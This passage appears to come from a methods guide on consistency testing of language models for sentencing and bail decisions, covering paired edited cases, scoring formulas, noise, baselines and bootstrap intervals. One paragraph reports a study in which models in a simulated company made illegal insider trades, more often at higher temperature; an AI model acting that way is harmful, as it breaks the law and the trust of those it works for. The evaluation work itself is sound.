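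Language models can help with this work. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) covers their use in finding metamorphic relations and writing edits, as well as tests of the models themselves. Language models are less reliable as the final check. Priest asked two models to look for changed facts in complaints that another model had rewritten in a different style. Both recognized at least 98 percent of the deliberate changes of fact. But in the rewrites, which were supposed to preserve every fact, one flagged an important change in 3.3 percent and the other in 11.7 percent. They rarely flagged the same rewrites, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

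### Running the model

With the pairs approved, the tester can run the experiment:

1. Draw 100 burglary cases at random from court files and put 50 aside for a final test.
2. Write the four versions of each remaining case.
3. Fix the prompt, the model version and the temperature at the settings a court would use.
4. Write down how to score every possible answer, including a refusal.
5. Ask about each version 20 times, in separate conversations and in random order.
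6. Ask about the unedited version another 20 times, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes.

This takes 50 × (4 × 20 + 20) = 5,000 runs. Because the runs are in random order, a mid-test change to the company's service won't affect only the edited copies.

Temperature can greatly affect a model's decisions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) repeatedly tested several models in a simulated company where they could trade illegally on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 made illegal trades in 5.3 percent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 percent at 0.6.

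The wording can matter even more. In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues gave nine models three moral dilemmas, each with five levels of stakes and five wordings. Changing only the wording shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one choice by up to 99 percentage points. A tester who can do 25,000 runs should therefore repeat the burglary experiment in five wordings. Both versions in each edited pair must still use the same wording, or the tester can't attribute a difference in output to the change in the record.

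### Scoring a chain

Suppose the model's median sentences for zero, one, two and three convictions are 12, 18, 16 and 24 months. From shortest to longest, they rank 1, 3, 2 and 4, when they should rank 1, 2, 3 and 4. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a sentence's actual and expected rank and n is the number of sentences. Here Σd² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The violation score that Fluri and colleagues used for forecasts is then V = (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1.

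Libert and colleagues use a different score, M, which divides the net change from one end of the chain to the other by the total movement along the way. A perfect score is 1. The burglar's sentence moves by 6, 2 and 8 months, or 16 in total, for a net change of 12, so M is 12/16 = 0.75. They applied the score to rates of choosing an action and corrected for the movement that chance would produce.

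Neither score is suitable on its own for a court, as these examples show. M appears here without the correction for chance.

| Sentences in months | V (0 is best) | M (1 is best) | Pairs that fall, out of 6 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 16, 24 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 months |
| 12, 23, 13, 24 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 | 10 months |
| 12, 18, 18, 18 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | Undefined | 1 | 0 | None |
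| 24, 18, 16, 12 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 months |

V depends only on ranks, so it treats a fall of 2 months and a fall of 10 months alike. It also gives a worse score to 12, 18, 18, 18, which contains no violation, than to 12, 18, 16, 24, where the sentence falls from 18 to 16. This happens because Spearman's correlation counts a tie as a partial failure to rise, although the law may allow the sentence to stay level.

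M accepts ties, but it also gives a perfect score to the last model, which shortens the sentence with each added conviction. Libert and colleagues designed M this way because their dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and they wanted to know only whether a model moves consistently in one direction. Only 5 of their 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9. That result is weak evidence about criminal cases, since models could score well by moving in either direction or by not moving at all. Averaging over the five wordings could also hide reversals within a single wording.

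The simplest way to score the burglary test is to count the pairs in which the sentence falls and report how far it falls. The tester should do this separately for each kind of edit, because an overall figure depends heavily on which edits the tester chose. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes experiments in which the average failure rate was 18 percent but the rate for one relation was 80 percent.

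### Ties, caps and missing answers

A tie passes a weak test, but the tester should report how many passes are ties. Some ties are correct because the sentence has already reached a legal maximum. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) describes a model for Chinese cases that keeps every prediction within the statutory range. If the maximum is 36 months and a defendant already gets 36, another conviction can't raise the sentence. The pair still belongs in the direction test because the sentence could fall, but it can't show whether the model responds to the conviction.

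Different kinds of punishment need a common order. Hu and colleagues converted Chinese sentences to months for some of their analyses:

| Punishment | Months |
|---|---|
| Two months of public surveillance | 1 |
| Life imprisonment | 400 |
| Suspended death sentence | 400 |
| Immediate death sentence | 600 |

Putting punishments on a numeric scale is convenient for a regression but can mislead a direction test. The scale gives life imprisonment and a suspended death sentence the same score, so the test would miss a change from one to the other. It counts six months of surveillance as 3 and two months in prison as 2, so replacing the surveillance with the prison term would look more lenient. A direction test needs only an order, which lawyers can supply without numbers. If they can't agree whether 12 months suspended is harsher than 6 months served immediately, the tester should leave that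 pair unscored.

The tester also needs a rule for refusals. If the model refuses to sentence the burglar once he has two convictions, counting the refusal as zero months would create a false violation. Leaving the refusal out could hide a real problem, especially if refusals become more common as records get longer. The tester should report the refusal rate for each length of record and calculate violations from the remaining answers.

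For a bail decision, the tester can score "undecided" first as a middle value and then as a missing answer. If the results differ greatly, the tester should report both.

### How much noise can produce

Before the burglar's trial, a court would have had to decide whether to release him. Suppose a model ignores his record completely and answers YES to release in 5 percent of runs. The tester asks once about the original and once about a copy with an extra conviction. The chance that the original gets NO and the copy gets YES is

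0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75 percent.

Nearly one pair in twenty therefore shows an outright reversal, although the conviction has no effect. With five worse versions of each defendant, the chance of at least one reversal is

0.95 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 21.5 percent.

Someone could write a headline from this test claiming that the model treats more than a fifth of defendants more favorably when their records are longer. In the 2023 experiment, outright reversals occurred for fewer than 1 percent of defendants, so GPT-3.5's answers must have been much steadier than this model's.

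Repeated draws remove most of these false reversals. If the tester asks five times about each version and takes the majority answer, this model's majority answer will be YES only about 0.12 percent of the time. The share of defendants with a reversal falls from 21.5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

A majority vote doesn't help when the model is evenly split. If it releases the man in half of its answers regardless of his record, the majority answers will be reversed in a quarter of pairs, whether the tester asks 5 times or 51. Comparing the release rates directly is better. Suppose the model releases the original man in 2 of 40 answers and the copy with the longer record in 10 of 40. If the record had no effect, a difference at least that large in the wrong direction would occur about 1.3 percent of the time.

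That would be fairly strong evidence if the tester had checked only one pair. Among 500 pairs, about six could meet the same threshold by chance. The tester should therefore ask again about every flagged pair and judge it only by the new answers, since the first answers are why it was flagged.

In the experiments with more than 900 checked violations, the researchers ran a large test of this kind by rerunning all 99,099 groups of prompts that had failed once. Over ten runs, including the first, 62 percent of the groups failed most of the time and 28 percent failed every time. The researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern. But more than a third of the groups failed in half of their runs or fewer, so a count of first-run failures would include many groups that pass at least half the time.

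### Baselines, paired tests and clusters

The extra runs on the unedited case provide a baseline. The tester pairs two answers to the identical prompt, treats the second as if it were for a worse record, and counts the "reversals". For the model with a 5 percent release rate, about 4.75 percent of pairs will be reversals. When Priest gave Jev the same complaint twice, the most likely remedy changed in 2.5 percent of cases.

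Subtracting the baseline from the violation rate can hide faults. Suppose an extra conviction correctly lowers the chance of release from 5 to 1 percent for most defendants. Noise would then produce reversals in only about 1 percent of their pairs (0.95 × 0.01). A tester who subtracted the 4.75 percent baseline could miss a small group of defendants for whom the conviction reliably leads to release.

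A paired test compares the number of changes in each direction. If the record has no effect, moves from NO to YES should be as common as moves from YES to NO. With 1,000 independent pairs and a release rate of 5 percent, the tester would expect about 48 of each. Ninety changes toward release and 48 toward detention would suggest that longer records make release more likely on average. Forty-eight toward release and 150 toward detention would suggest the opposite, but some of the 48 could still be repeatable reversals, which the tester can identify only by repeating the questions about those defendants.

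Pairs from the same defendant are not independent, because they share an original answer and most of the facts. Suppose a tester checks 200 defendants with five pairs each and finds 50 violations, a rate of 5 percent. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.6 to 6.4 percent. But if ten defendants account for all 50 violations, the result amounts to ten failures among 200 people, and the interval widens to about 2 to 8 percent.

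A cluster bootstrap handles this automatically. A program draws 200 defendants at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and takes all five pairs for each. It calculates the violation rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Priest used this method, drawing whole complaints with all their rewritten versions.

If a test finds no violations, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, which is too optimistic. As a simple rule, with no violations among n independently chosen defendants, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 defendants.

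### Adding a sensitivity test

A model that always denies bail passes every direction test because its output never changes. Each direction test therefore needs a matching sensitivity test, which checks that a large change in a fact moves the output in the right direction.

For the burglars, the tester can compare no convictions with three recent and similar ones across all 50 cases. English law does not require a longer sentence in every one of them, since a court may have reasons to keep it level. But a model that never lengthened a sentence would clearly be ignoring a fact that the law tells courts to consider. Here are three possible results:

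| Model | Sentence shorter | No change | Sentence longer | Explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | The model ignores the record |
| 2 | 2% | 38% | 60% | The model usually uses the record correctly |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% | The changes are mostly noise |

A tester who reported only the first column would rank the first model highest, although all its passes are vacuous. The second model may have a real fault in the 2 percent of cases where the sentence got shorter, so the tester should rerun those cases. The same-prompt baseline will show whether noise can explain the third model's results.

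Priest ran a sensitivity test on 200 complaints by adding a documented mistake by the bank and a loss in dollars. On a scale where no action is 0, a non-monetary remedy is 1 and money is 2, the edit raised the average outcome by 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-5-mini and 0.76 for Jev. Edits that weakened the complaint lowered the average. In all three systems, the difference between strong and weak facts was at least 49 times the largest effect of writing style, compared with the minimum of five times that Priest had set in advance. The systems were therefore responding to the content of the complaints, even though style had little effect.

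A sensitivity test must check whether the output changed and in which direction. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) combines legal edits that should change a model's answer with edits that shouldn't. It defines "change alignment" as the share of edits in the first group after which the answer is different. By that measure, a sentence that got shorter after an aggravating fact was added would count as a success. The paper's other scores catch some of these errors by comparing the statutes the model chose with the correct ones.

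GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for change alignment, but it kept the same answer after only 6 percent of the edits that should have changed nothing. A model whose answer changes after almost any edit can evidently look sensitive to the law. The 6 percent figure overstates how unstable GPT-5.2 would be in ordinary use, because those edits included text designed to mislead it and the answer was a whole set of statutes. Still, the result is a good reason to test irrelevant edits alongside important ones.

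### Random and targeted search

Testing randomly chosen burglary cases estimates how often similar cases have violations, but it finds rare faults slowly. If one pair in 1,000 fails, a tester who checks 500 pairs has only about a 39 percent chance of finding a failure.

A targeted search covers cases where failures are more likely. One method that takes little compute is to run the original cases first, then focus on those in which the model is nearly undecided. When Fluri and colleagues reworded random facts in human-rights cases, their classifier changed its verdict only where its original estimate was close to 50 percent. Another method is to start from a violation and try small variations, such as a different charge or one more conviction.

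Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that the chess engine Leela evaluated differently after a rotation or reflection that should have made no difference. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They compared random search with a targeted search that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the positions that have produced the largest differences so far.

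| Difference in evaluation | Random search | Targeted search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |

The targeted search found at least four times as many differences above 0.5 but fewer above 0.05, and its results varied between runs. Its percentages measure how well the search worked and don't estimate how often Leela makes such mistakes in ordinary games. The random percentages don't either, because the test used artificial positions without pawns.

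The same problem would arise in court. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of pairs involving burglars who are also on bail for another offence, and on no others. If these defendants make up 1 percent of burglary cases, the overall failure rate is 0.1 percent. A tester who searched only this group would report 10 percent. Both figures are correct, but a court that wants to know how many of its defendants are affected would need the overall rate.

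A tester can estimate the overall fault rate by sampling each group separately and weighting each group's result by its share of the court's caseload. This doesn't work with a genetic algorithm, because cases have no fixed chance of being selected. It is better to estimate the rate from a random sample and use the targeted search only to find faults. With a language model, a search based on single answers also tends to collect cases that looked faulty only by chance, so the cases it finds need new runs too.

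Even when the sample is random, the test's failure rate is not the rate at which the model would make wrong decisions in use, because courts never have to decide the edited cases.

### Acting on a violation

Once repeated runs and a lawyer have confirmed a violation, the tester will want to find its cause. In ordinary software, the tester can usually trace a failed test to a line of code that can be corrected. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that the cause of a failure in a language model may lie in billions of parameters learned from data the tester has never seen. The tester can change the prompt or filter the output, but won't know whether this has fixed the underlying fault.

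Such a repair can also cause new failures. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts more consistent by telling it to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 52.6 to 37.1 percent, but strong disagreements between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 30.8 to 41.3 percent. After any repair, the burglary tester should therefore repeat the direction, sensitivity and wording tests on the 50 cases set aside at the start. If the tester uses those cases to make further repairs, the next test will need new ones.
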